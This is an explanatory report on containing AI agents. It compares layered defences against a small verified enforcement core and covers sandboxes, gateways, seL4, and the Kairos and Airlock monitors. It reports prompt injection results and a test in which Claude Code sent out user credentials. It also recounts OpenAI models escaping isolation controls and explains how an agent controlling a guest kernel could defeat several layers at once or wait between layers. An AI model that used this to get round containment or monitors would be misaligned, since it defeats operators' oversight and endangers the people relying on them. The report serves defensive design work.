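# Common-mode failures and insider collusion in the containment of AI agents

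## What contains an AI agent, and how the parts can fail together

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by running code, reading files, sending messages or calling other software. The model uses the result of each action to choose the next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, which plans; a harness, which turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text; and a scaffold, which supplies tools such as web access or memory.

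Containment means limiting what an AI agent can reach and do. Operators seldom rely on one barrier. The agent runs in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), a separate program checks its requests, passwords and keys are stored where the agent cannot read them, human administrators control the rules, and a log records activity. Each of these is a boundary, a point where something blocks, checks or limits the agent's access or actions. Security engineers call this layering of boundaries defence in depth.

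The benefit of stacking boundaries depends on their failing separately. In a common-mode failure, one cause defeats several boundaries, so five may protect no better than one. The problem has become more pressing since July 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models got past isolation controls and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure.

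Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes protections that shape what an agent tends to do, such as training and instructions, from those that limit what it can do, such as sandboxes and network rules. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and an agent that reads outside material all day gives the attacker many chances to try. On a benchmark of these attacks, attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

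### One payment, step by step

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to pay supplier invoices. The model and its harness run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Every payment must go through a gateway, a program that runs outside the virtual machine but on the same physical computer, called the host. The gateway holds the credentials for the company's bank account and checks each payment against a policy. The policy allows a payment of up to €10,000 if it goes to a supplier on the company's books and is for an open purchase order.

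Two administrators maintain the policy, and both must approve a change before it takes effect. They log in through the same identity provider, the service that confirms who a user is. The bank account numbers come from a supplier record that the purchasing staff keep up to date.

An invoice for €4,200 arrives from a paper supplier. The model reads it and writes a line of text proposing to pay that amount. The text has no effect until the harness turns it into a request. The request must first leave the virtual machine, whose network rules allow traffic only to the gateway.

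The gateway compares the request with the policy. Its check consists of fixed rules, though operators often add other checks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common arrangement of a rule layer, one or more language models acting as judges, and sometimes a human reviewer. If the request passes, the gateway looks up the supplier's account number, attaches the bank credential and sends the order to the bank. It then writes the request, the decision and the result to the audit log, which is too late to stop this payment but may help someone who reads the log stop a later one.

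The agent never holds the bank credential. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, follows the same principle, keeping credentials in the host's keychain and none in the virtual machine. A key that was never in the agent's environment cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an attacker or the model itself.

The administrators in the example also don't have to approve each payment. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw, and became less attentive as they saw more prompts.

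The gateway is the enforcement layer here, which allows or refuses an agent's actions according to a policy. It depends on the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart), the processor and its firmware. The trusted computing base of a security guarantee is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

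The lowest layer is the hardware root of trust, the chip-level keys and firmware on which all later checks of the machine's identity and software depend. This hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement about which software the machine started with. Some processors can also run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware shields from the host that runs it. The payments agent currently uses neither attestation nor a confidential virtual machine.

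### Coincidence, spread and common cause

Suppose money is missing and an investigator finds that two boundaries failed. The failures may be unrelated. For example, someone might have mistyped a network rule for the virtual machine last week, and a bug in the gateway might have let through a payment over the limit this morning. If each boundary fails on one occasion in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both fail on one occasion in ten thousand.

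If five stacked AI safety techniques fail independently, and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion, the figure given in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). Such low probabilities explain much of the appeal of defence in depth.

Alternatively, the failure of one part may have caused the next to fail. For example, an attacker who controls the virtual machine might use a flaw in how the gateway reads requests to take over the gateway too. Unintentional errors can also spread. Reid and colleagues describe cascading failures in which one agent passes on a mistaken output and the next agent accepts it as valid. To stop this kind of spread, designers divide a system into compartments, which should stay unaffected when an attacker takes over another part.

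The remaining possibility is a single cause that defeats both boundaries directly. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines these as failures of items "which would otherwise be considered independent of one another, resulting from a single cause". IADC Lexicon's *Common Cause Failure*, an entry in a drilling industry glossary, adds that the failures are not consequences of each other, which distinguishes them from a failure that spreads. If a bad hypervisor update exposes the virtual machine and the gateway together, neither failure causes the other, so even perfect isolation between the two would not prevent both from failing.

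In this report, common-mode failure means any failure of several boundaries from one cause. Reliability engineers usually call this "common-cause failure". Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014) also requires the parts to fail in the same manner. That narrower definition is of little use in containment, because one cause can lead a gateway to approve too much and a log to record too little.

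These three kinds of joint failure have different remedies. Adding another boundary helps when parts fail together by coincidence. When a failure spreads from one part to another, the designer can narrow or close the connection between them. Neither measure does much about a common cause, which requires removing the shared dependency or making it much harder to break.

Attackers make it somewhat harder to separate failures that spread from failures with a common cause. If an agent breaks out of its virtual machine and gains control of the host, the failure has spread from one part to another, and the host then becomes a common cause of failure for everything else that runs on it. Timing can also differ. The drilling glossary notes a general view that common-cause failures occur at once or within a short time of each other. That is reasonable for pumps and valves, but an intruder can find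 a shared weakness and wait months to use it.

Counting isolation mechanisms can overstate how well an agent is contained, because several may depend on the same component. According to Anthropic's description of Claude Cowork, its virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two operate outside the guest's kernel, the core of the operating system within the virtual machine, and would still work if an agent gained full control inside. The other four depend on that kernel, so the operator should count on only the outer two in that case. Anthropic kept the four minimal for this reason and relies mainly on the other two.

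### How the payments agent's boundaries fail together

Compromised enforcement or hardware is the most direct route to joint failure. Whoever controls the gateway controls the policy check, the bank credential and the entries that go into the log, which look like separate protections on a diagram. Someone who controls the firmware or hardware beneath the gateway controls all three too, and may also be able to falsify the evidence the company would use to judge whether the machine is sound.

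Otherwise unrelated boundaries can fail together when they share infrastructure. The virtual machine and the gateway run on the same host, so one flaw in the hypervisor can expose both. The two administrators share an identity provider, so an intruder who controls it can log in as each of them and supply both approvals, even if neither administrator has done anything wrong.

Collusion is cooperation between people or components whose separation the design relies on, and it needs no technical flaw. The rule that both administrators must approve a policy change is a form of separation of duty, which means that no one person can complete a sensitive action alone. If the two administrators agree to allow payments to their own account, the identity provider and the gateway both work correctly, the first confirming who they are and the second applying the new policy, and the payments go through.

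A correct authorisation can also rest on a wrong fact. Somebody posing as the paper supplier persuades the purchasing staff to enter a new account number. The invoice is real, the amount is within the limit and the purchase order is open, so the gateway pays the impostor. This is a failure of external consistency, the agreement between a system's records and the facts in the world. The log doesn't reveal the fraud either, because it contains an ordinary approved payment. Anthropic reports the same difficulty where poisoned material has steered an agent into sending data out, because the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call".

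Engineers write such a list as minimal cut sets. Each is a set of failures, with none that could be left out, that together are enough to cause the unwanted outcome, in this case a payment to the wrong account. If we assume the worst about the agent, that it will request any payment at all, then control of the gateway, control of the host, control of the identity provider, and a false entry in the supplier record are each a cut set with a single member. Only collusion has two members, one for each administrator.

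The virtual machine appears in none of these sets, because a bad request can leave by the same route as a good one. It still helps by making it harder for the agent to reach the host and the gateway. But in four cases out of five, a company could lose money without several things going wrong, even though it has a virtual machine, a gateway, a credential store, two administrators and a log.

### What a second boundary adds

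For two boundaries A and B, the chance that both fail is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

The formula holds whether or not the boundaries are independent. They are independent when the last term equals B's ordinary failure rate, so that A's failure doesn't change the chance that B fails. Reliability engineers often describe dependence with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also bring down its redundant partners. If A and B each fail once in a hundred occasions and the beta factor is one tenth, both fail together about once in a thousand, ten times as often as they would if they were independent.

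Defence in depth relies on the independence of its layers, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), but people often rely on that independence without checking how much of it they have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Yang tried to measure how often checks fail together, at least for the kind of check that a gateway performs. He ran a set of fixed rules and several language-model judges on 560 proposed agent actions that should have been blocked. The rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, both would have missed about 1.4% of the actions, and both missed 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their failures were independent, but both missed 5.2%. A judge placed behind the rules therefore failed on about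 9% of the actions the rules let through, close to its ordinary rate, while a judge placed behind another judge failed on about half of the actions the first judge let through.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers, n, chosen so that gⁿ equals the observed joint miss rate, where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The pair of judges is equivalent to about 1.3 layers, and the rules combined with a judge are equivalent to just over 2. These figures count an action as caught if a gate refers it to a human.

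The experiment did not test attacks adapted to the gates, and Yang warns against taking a value near 2 as protection from an attacker who targets the cases that both gates miss. On a set of cases outside the rules' intended domain, the rules alone missed 52.9%. The experiment also compares checks that read the same text, so it doesn't cover failures that come from a shared host or from two administrators who know each other.

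The dispute over containment is largely about that conditional term, or how much protection a second boundary adds once the first has failed. Advocates of several independent layers think designers can keep the term low by choosing boundaries that differ enough in kind. Advocates of one small enforcement core rooted in hardware doubt that anyone can show this for many large, interconnected components, and would rather work on making the first failure rare. Others hold that shared causes limit both strategies. The layers may all rest on one host or one identity provider, and even a flawless core will pay the wrong account if the supplier record is false.

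## The case for several independent layers

Every boundary around an AI agent probably has flaws that its operator doesn't know about. Software has bugs, people mistype settings, reviewers get tired and models misjudge requests. Advocates of layering accept this and argue that an operator who can't build a flawless boundary can still build several imperfect ones that fail for different reasons, so that each is likely to stop what gets past the one before it.

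### The multiplication argument

Suppose an agent must get past three boundaries to cause harm, and each boundary fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same attempt is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

An operator with a single boundary would have to make it 10,000 times more reliable to do as well. That is rarely possible with software and even harder with a human reviewer, but the operator may be able to add a second and third boundary of ordinary quality.

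Layers matter even more when an agent can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through a boundary, regardless of earlier attempts, an agent that makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If it must get through three such boundaries in the same attempt, and they fail independently, its chance over 100 attempts is about 0.01%. An agent that learns from each refusal would have a better chance in both cases.

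Multiplying the failure rates assumes that each later boundary fails only once in 100 even on attempts that have got past the earlier ones. If the third boundary instead fails on half of those attempts, harm gets through once in 20,000 attempts. That is 50 times worse than one in a million but still 200 times better than one boundary alone, so layering can be worthwhile even when the boundaries' failures are substantially dependent.

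Each boundary must also be able to stop the harm by itself. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a review of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Raftari (2026) scores six parts of containment from 0 to 1: scope, identity, network, storage, monitoring and response. He suggests taking the lowest score as the overall assurance, or multiplying the scores if failures are roughly independent. Six scores of 0.9 multiply to about 0.53, because the formula describes a system that needs all its parts to work. If any one part were enough, six independent parts that each failed one time in ten would all fail at once only one time in a million.

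An operator therefore has to count boundaries separately for each kind of harm. In the payments example, neither the log nor the virtual machine counts as a boundary against a false invoice.

### Three designs for three products

Anthropic has published figures on how some of its layers perform and described how it contains Claude in three products. The containment designs differ according to where the agent runs and who uses it.

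When Claude writes code in the chat service claude.ai, the code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container, a closed-off environment whose files last only for the session. Software called gVisor separates the container from the server's operating system. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so a misbehaving agent can do little damage there. The agent is also less useful, because it can't reach the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions. Anthropic's main concern with this product was protecting its own infrastructure and keeping customers apart from one another.

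Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer, with access to files, commands and the network. At launch its main boundary was the user, who had to approve commands, network access and changes to files. Users approved about 93% of the approval prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox, enforced by the computer's operating system, that allows file changes only inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

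The approval figure doesn't show how often a reviewer misses a harmful request, because it measures how often people say yes, and most of the requests were presumably harmless. Raftari proposes measuring the miss rate directly by planting forbidden requests among ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) takes over the reviewer's job and decides which commands may run without asking the user. It misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, roughly those that go beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. That miss rate makes it a weak check by itself, but in front of a sandbox that fails for unrelated reasons, it would cut the number of bad actions reaching the sandbox by a factor of about six. Anthropic describes it as one layer inside a sandbox, not a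 replacement for the sandbox.

People and models can also fail together. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that contained a malicious step. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the user's credentials to an outside server. The instruction looked legitimate to the colleague, and also to Claude, whose defences depend heavily on what the user appears to want. Limits on network access and on which files the agent can open would still have worked, because they don't depend on anyone's judgement of the instruction.

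Claude Cowork is for office workers, who usually can't judge whether a technical command is safe. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that is always on, and put the agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. In the original design, no component outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception. Claude Code has a privileged process that can, because it decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox. If a malicious instruction persuades the model, or the user carelessly approves a command, that process may run the command without the sandbox. The sandbox is therefore only partly independent of the model and the user.

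### Six mechanisms that may count as three

As the previous section explained, four of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine depend on the guest's kernel, and the other two work outside it. The kernel determines which user may open a file, which requests a program may make of the operating system and what traffic may leave. Software with full administrative control of the guest can change those rules. An agent with that control doesn't have to defeat the four inner mechanisms one by one, because it controls the kernel that enforces them.

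Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six mechanisms fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all six fail together once in a trillion times. But if an agent gains control of the guest one time in 100 and this disables four mechanisms at once, the joint failure rate rises to one in a million, the same as for three independent mechanisms.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the controls that the virtual machine itself enforces include network filtering, restrictions on requests to the operating system and separation between user sessions. Controls like these still stop ordinary mistakes and any attack that doesn't gain full control of the machine.

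If the protections inside the virtual machine fail, the hypervisor still separates the virtual machine from the computer it runs on. The agent can see only two folders on that computer, the workspace folder the user chose and a settings folder. An agent in full control of the virtual machine could ruin the files in the workspace, but to reach the rest of the disk it would also have to break the hypervisor or find some other way out.

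The virtual machine constrains only what runs inside it. Anthropic later moved the part of Cowork that converses, plans and calls tools out of the virtual machine, because any failure at startup had made the whole product unusable. According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, shell commands and code written by the model still run inside, while the built-in file tools and web fetching run in the desktop application, where a permission system governs them. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still constrains the code that the agent executes. But opening a file with a built-in tool bypasses the hypervisor, so the number of layers between the agent and a file depends on whether it uses a built-in tool or a shell command.

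### What counts as independent

Boundaries can fail through attack or error, and the incidents Raftari compares include both. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in supporting software to get out of their test environment. Models from Anthropic and Google reached real organisations because test environments that were supposed to be closed had a live internet connection. Raftari concludes that a separate policy layer should refuse actions outside the approved scope even when the isolation beneath it has failed. Such a layer helps only if it doesn't share the flaw or faulty setting that caused the isolation to fail.

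Advocates of layering therefore want boundaries to be separate in several respects. One is privilege, meaning that control of one boundary shouldn't bring the power to change another. In Cowork, an agent that controls the guest still can't change the two outer mechanisms. Control of the virtual machine doesn't let an agent change the payments company's gateway, but anyone who controls the host can change it.

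The layers also need separate identities. Raftari argues that the systems that control, log and shut down an agent should use accounts and infrastructure that the agent can't reach. He also wants credentials that are unique to each run and expire quickly. If two layers accept the same administrator password, anyone who steals it can get past both.

For networks, he recommends enforcing outgoing traffic limits outside the part of the system the agent controls. OpenAI plans something similar for its riskier research workloads. Its technical report on the July incident describes two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and an independent one in the surrounding cluster of computers. Further controls should prevent a workload, or a compromised service, from changing its own network limits.

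Operators sometimes have a good reason to put a safeguard where it is less independent of the agent. After data left Cowork through an approved domain, Anthropic added a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The filter runs inside the virtual machine, where Cowork requests can be identified, because the company's servers can't distinguish them from other requests. An agent with full control of the virtual machine could presumably get around the filter.

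Separate codebases matter because two boundaries built from the same code share its bugs. But writing new code just for variety carries its own risk. Across its three products, Anthropic found that the established hypervisors, gVisor and the standard system filters held, while the flaws appeared in components its own engineers had built around them. A custom layer may be more independent than a second copy of a mature one and still fail more often. Combining mature components with different origins avoids some of this risk.

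Two layers can contain the same mistake even when they share no code. If one engineer sets both the virtual machine's network rules and the gateway's payment policy, a misunderstanding about what the agent needs may end up in both. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields including defence, banking and telecommunications. One of them, a telecoms architect, held that the AI that produces an output and the AI that guards against bad outputs should be separate systems. The architect compared this to the rule that programmers shouldn't test their own code: "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should." The paper describes the principle as requiring independent development and training, and architectural separation.

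One experienced participant drew that principle from software development, and Bosch and colleagues didn't measure its effect. Another participant described having one language model check the output of a different one. Yang's experiment gives some reason for caution about this, because a language-model judge shared far more of its misses with another judge than with fixed rules. A guardian that works differently may add more than one that is merely a different model.

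After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs several overlapping and independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation, and that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust." According to OpenAI, a group of agents would then have to get around all of these controls simultaneously.

An agent has to defeat all the layers simultaneously only if somebody notices the first failure. Otherwise, it can defeat one layer, stay there, and work on the next. The three-layer calculation leaves this out because it treats each attempt as a single pass through all the layers. Independent detection and mitigation make this approach harder by giving operators a chance to repair the first layer before the agent defeats the second. Independence matters because a monitor that runs on the system it watches may fail along with that system.

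### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sets out an official version of the layered approach. Six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the release on 1 May 2026.

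The agencies reason that a failure in any component of an agent system could compromise the whole system, so an operator should not rely on a single mechanism. They recommend overlapping layers of controls at every point where information enters or leaves, including user inputs, calls to tools and the model itself. Agents with different functions should be kept separate, with strict controls on what they pass to one another.

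The agencies recommend guardrails ranging from fixed rules to anomaly detection and specialised machine-learning filters, with a second agent checking new tasks against policy before they run. They also recommend keeping high-risk agents in their own domains and giving agents no write access to logs. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human approve high-stakes actions as well.

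The agencies ask for overlapping layers, which is a weaker requirement than independence. For monitoring, they do ask for several independent systems that check agents' reports and the logs against each other. But they give no test for whether two layers are independent, so an operator could follow the advice with five controls that all run on one host.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend a centralised policy decision point, a single service that verifies identity and authorisation for each request. The service can be one of several layers, and it makes rules easier to apply consistently. But every layer that relies on its decisions will share its errors, so the Directorate and its partners would presumably want it to be especially strong.

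On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the OpenAI incident by repeating the call for multiple, overlapping layers. It added that controls specific to AI should complement established security practices, not replace them. The joint guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which limits the damage if every layer fails.

### What independence costs

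Separate layers are expensive. Bosch and colleagues identify cost as the characteristic limitation of trusting the architecture around a model instead of the model itself. This approach can require duplicate models, more complicated infrastructure and separate data stores, and organisations with less at stake often settle for cheaper ways of establishing trust. Reliability can also suffer, as it did with Cowork's startup failures. A company that separates everything as described above would need more administrators, credentials and software to keep up to date, each of which is another source of mistakes.

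Isolation can also weaken detection. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which watches each computer for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as one opaque process, because the isolation that contains the agent also blocks monitoring. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Adding a virtual machine may therefore weaken another layer of protection, and the multiplication argument doesn't account for this.

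Layers also have to be designed to be independent, and designers don't yet have good measurements to guide them. Raftari warns that layers offer little protection when several of them depend on the same service or credential, and calls for measuring how strongly their failures are correlated. He predicts that network limits enforced outside the agent's environment will withstand more adaptive attacks than a proxy administered within it. He proposes testing what each of his layers contributes by adding them one at a time, but he hasn't run the experiment, and the advantage of separation remains a hypothesis in his paper.

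Layers that are independent when installed can become connected later. OpenAI notes that security gaps often arise from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. It plans to use its own models to test its research environments regularly for such gaps. The telecoms architect's principle would count against this, since a tester trained much like the agent may overlook the same things. But the resemblance could also help, because a similar model is more likely to try the routes the agent would take.

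## The case for one small enforcement core rooted in hardware

Critics of layering doubt that anyone can know how well a stack of boundaries works. Five boundaries form ten pairs, any of which might share a cause of failure, and three or more boundaries might also fail at once. Adding a sixth boundary creates five more pairs. Each boundary also has its own code, settings and administrators, which change from week to week.

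These critics would instead have one component decide which actions the agent may take. The agent couldn't alter or bypass this component, and it would be small enough for people to check completely. Flaws elsewhere would then matter much less, because an agent that took over the rest of the system would still need this component's permission to act. The operator would only have to work out whether this one boundary works, rather than how often many boundaries fail together.

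### The reference monitor

The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported an expert panel's conclusions to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Most computer security of the time kept outsiders out, but the panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run programs on the machine. An AI agent that can run code is in much the same position.

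Anderson didn't think patching could make existing systems safe. Their designers had added protections piecemeal, so nobody could tell whether every place that needed a check had one. As far as the panel knew, every team that tried to break into these systems had succeeded, and repairing the flaws a team found didn't show that no others remained. Even if a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown.

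The panel's alternative was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the permitted uses in the cells. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

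A system can easily satisfy one of these requirements by breaking another, as Anderson showed with a Honeywell computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system did work on the program's behalf, so some accesses went unchecked. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would close this gap, but the operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify completely. Testers had also broken into the operating system several times, so it wasn't tamper-proof.

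The payments company's gateway has the same problem. Every payment goes through it, but anyone who controls the host can change it. The host's operating system and hypervisor are therefore also part of the mechanism, and together they contain far more code than anyone can check completely.

The reference monitor also depends on conditions it does not enforce. Anderson assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the equipment, that nobody interferes with communications, and that the hardware works.

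### Keeping the parts separate

Designers applied the idea by building security kernels, operating system cores that carried out all the trusted functions. *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 1984) reports that these kernels tended to become large, complex and unstructured. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) had already attributed this problem to the attempt to impose one security rule on a whole system.

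One of his examples is a device that passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Its kernel let information flow only towards the more classified system. But the device also had to send messages the other way once a human officer had approved them, so its designers added privileged programs that bypassed the kernel's rule. Verifying those programs took far more resources than planned.

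Rushby proposed a separation kernel, which makes one computer behave like separate computers joined by a few fixed wires. Individual components, not the kernel, enforce the system's security policy, and each has a narrow job that someone can specify and check.

He illustrates this with an encryption device that sits between a computer and a network and must keep unencrypted user data off the network. The software on the computer's side is too complicated to verify. It can reach the network side through the encryption unit or through a bypass for addressing information, where a small program called a censor inspects what passes through. If the kernel provides no other route, the software can't send out much unencrypted data even if it is faulty or hostile.

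Proving that no other route exists takes some ingenuity, because the permitted routes get in the way. Rushby's method is to cut them on paper, by replacing each piece of shared memory with two unconnected pieces, and then to prove that the components are completely isolated. Suppose the machine is in state X, carries out one operation for component A and ends in state Y. Write A(X) for what A can observe of state X, and B(X) for what another component, B, can observe. The proof must show that

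A(Y) = f(A(X)) and B(Y) = B(X),

where f is the operation A would have carried out on a computer of its own. In other words, A gets the result it would have got alone, and B can't tell that anything happened. Four further conditions cover input and output devices, and one of them is that a device belonging to B can't change what A observes.

Rushby described a working separation kernel that occupied about 5,000 words of memory on a PDP-11 minicomputer. It was this small partly because its designers accepted restrictions on the system. Each component had a fixed area of memory and ran until it released the processor. The designers also banned direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without passing through the processor's protections.

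A separation kernel would isolate the payments agent from the gateway, but the gateway would still have to decide which payments to allow. People could check the kernel and the gateway independently, which makes the work easier, though the company would need both to be correct.

### What the proof of seL4 covers

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) showed that a useful kernel can be verified. The seL4 kernel is a microkernel, an operating system core cut down to basic functions such as managing memory and passing messages between programs. The paper proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always behave as its specification requires.

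They described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed version that includes the data structures, and the C code itself. They then proved that each lower level correctly implements the one above it, using software that checks every step. The proof covers every possible case as long as its assumptions hold, whereas testing covers only the cases that are tried.

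The work also shows why size matters. A kernel depends on invariants, which are facts that must stay true, such as that every link in a list of waiting tasks points to the right place. Any code in the kernel could break an invariant, so the proof must show that none of it does. About 80% of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved concerned preserving invariants. Anyone who adds a function must therefore prove both that it is correct and that it doesn't break the invariants the existing code depends on.

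The original seL4 proof covered a single processor and assumed that the compiler, the boot code and some low-level code were correct. According to the seL4 project, later proofs show that the machine code matches the C code for some configurations. Others show that the kernel stops programs from altering each other's data, interfering with each other's resources or learning each other's information without authorisation. Not every platform has all of these proofs.

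The project reports no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code and in mature but unverified configurations, including those for multicore processors and for hardware virtualisation on Intel-type processors. This self-reported record supports the case for proof fairly well, since the defects were in unverified code. It is less reassuring for AI containment, because agents often run on multicore servers that use hardware virtualisation.

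seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the operator must still take on trust. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code must be correct. Devices with direct memory access must be absent or behave properly, which is the problem that Rushby's designers solved by banning them. The proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing channels, through which one program learns about another from how long operations take.

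Someone also has to configure the system correctly. If an administrator gives the agent write access to the gateway's memory, seL4 will allow the agent to use it.

### Kairos and the last reversible moment

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies the reference monitor to AI agents. It assumes that the agent may be fully adversarial, able to run any code and try to mislead the monitor. It puts the whole agent in a small virtual machine and the monitor outside it, on the host. The agent can reach the outside world through three channels: the files in its working folder, the network, and the terminal where the user sets the task and reads the answer.

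A tool call and a script the agent has just written both end up as file operations and network requests. They reach the monitor in the same form, so it doesn't need a list of the agent's tools.

This arrangement guarantees that every effect on the outside world passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that an effect the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

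Waiting until the last reversible moment gives the monitor more evidence. In one example, an agent follows an online guide that tells it to install a script in a software project. Legitimate projects routinely install such scripts, so blocking the installation would disrupt ordinary work. Kairos lets the agent continue on a copy of the files. When the script later runs and tries to send out the user's private key, the policy blocks the transmission, and the monitor can then discard the script as well.

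Requests that change something elsewhere can also wait, while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer, for example when it fetches a web page, the monitor has to decide before sending the request.

The operator's policy names trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. Kairos refuses any action that a rule forbids. It releases an action at once if the values that control it, such as the recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the policy allows the data to go to its destination. A separate language model or a human decides the remaining cases but can't overturn a refusal.

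On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 prompt injection cases, Kairos cut the success rate of attacks on an agent running GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without an attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about the same as the 82.7% with no defence. Hempel and colleagues also tried a strict version that refused every action the policy couldn't clear, instead of holding it for a later decision. Attacks succeeded about as often, so the fixed policy provided most of the protection. Holding actions kept the agent useful, since it completed only 42.7% of its tasks under the strict version.

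The success rate of attacks that adapted to the defence fell from 52.4% to 8.8%. Those attackers saw only whether each attempt worked, so attackers with more information might succeed more often. On a third benchmark, with more open-ended tasks, the agent under attack completed 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% in published results for an undefended agent. Later steps often needed the result of an action that the monitor was still holding.

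All these figures measure the decisions, not the containment. The benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to turn tool calls into events for the monitor, without a virtual machine. They measured the real boundary separately, and it added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is very little compared with the time a model takes to respond.

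The guarantees hold only if the three channels are the only ways out and the host, the isolation software and the monitor all work correctly. The model provider must also not be colluding with an attacker, because Kairos logs traffic to the provider but never blocks it. Hempel and colleagues exclude escapes from the virtual machine, hidden channels, attacks on availability and harm done by the text of the agent's answer. Escapes are a large exclusion, given that OpenAI's models got past isolation controls in July.

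They also assume a less hostile agent when deciding which actions to release, one that may follow malicious instructions but doesn't deliberately disguise where its data came from. If the agent does disguise this, the monitor still controls every effect but may approve the wrong ones.

Kairos makes a good case that every effect passes through the monitor, as Anderson's standard requires, but it assumes that the mechanism is tamper-proof and small. That mechanism includes the whole host, so the trusted part is much larger than seL4.

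### Airlock, step by step

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Imperial College London and Microsoft, describes a system that removes the host's operating system and hypervisor from the trusted computing base. The system runs the agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another. If both ran in the same one, the hardware would still shield them from the host, but an agent that took over the machine would take over its supervisor too.

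The user first gives the supervising machine a list of network destinations the agent may reach, a list of files it may read or write, and the credentials it needs. Each machine then gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other machine by a hash, a short fingerprint of the software that machine started with. If the policies agree and the fingerprints match, the firmware sets up memory that only these two machines can use. It also stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host. Neither the host nor the agent can change these arrangements afterwards.

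The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk. It has one virtual device for network connections and one for files, and the supervising machine operates both. When the agent requests a connection, the supervising machine checks the destination and the type of request, opens the connection itself and passes the data across. When the agent requests a file, the supervising machine checks the path before reading or writing.

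The agent receives only stand-in credentials. The supervising machine replaces them with the real ones in requests to approved destinations, so the agent can't read the real credentials on its own machine even if it fully controls that machine. An outside service might still reveal a real credential by repeating it in a reply, as Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge.

Attestation then lets an outsider check the pair. The signed statement covers the software the supervising machine started with, the identity of the agent's machine, the memory that only the two machines share, and the ban on sharing memory with the host. A bank could accept payment orders only from an agent confined in this way under a policy the bank knows. But attestation describes how the machines started and can't show that the software is still sound or that the agent is honest.

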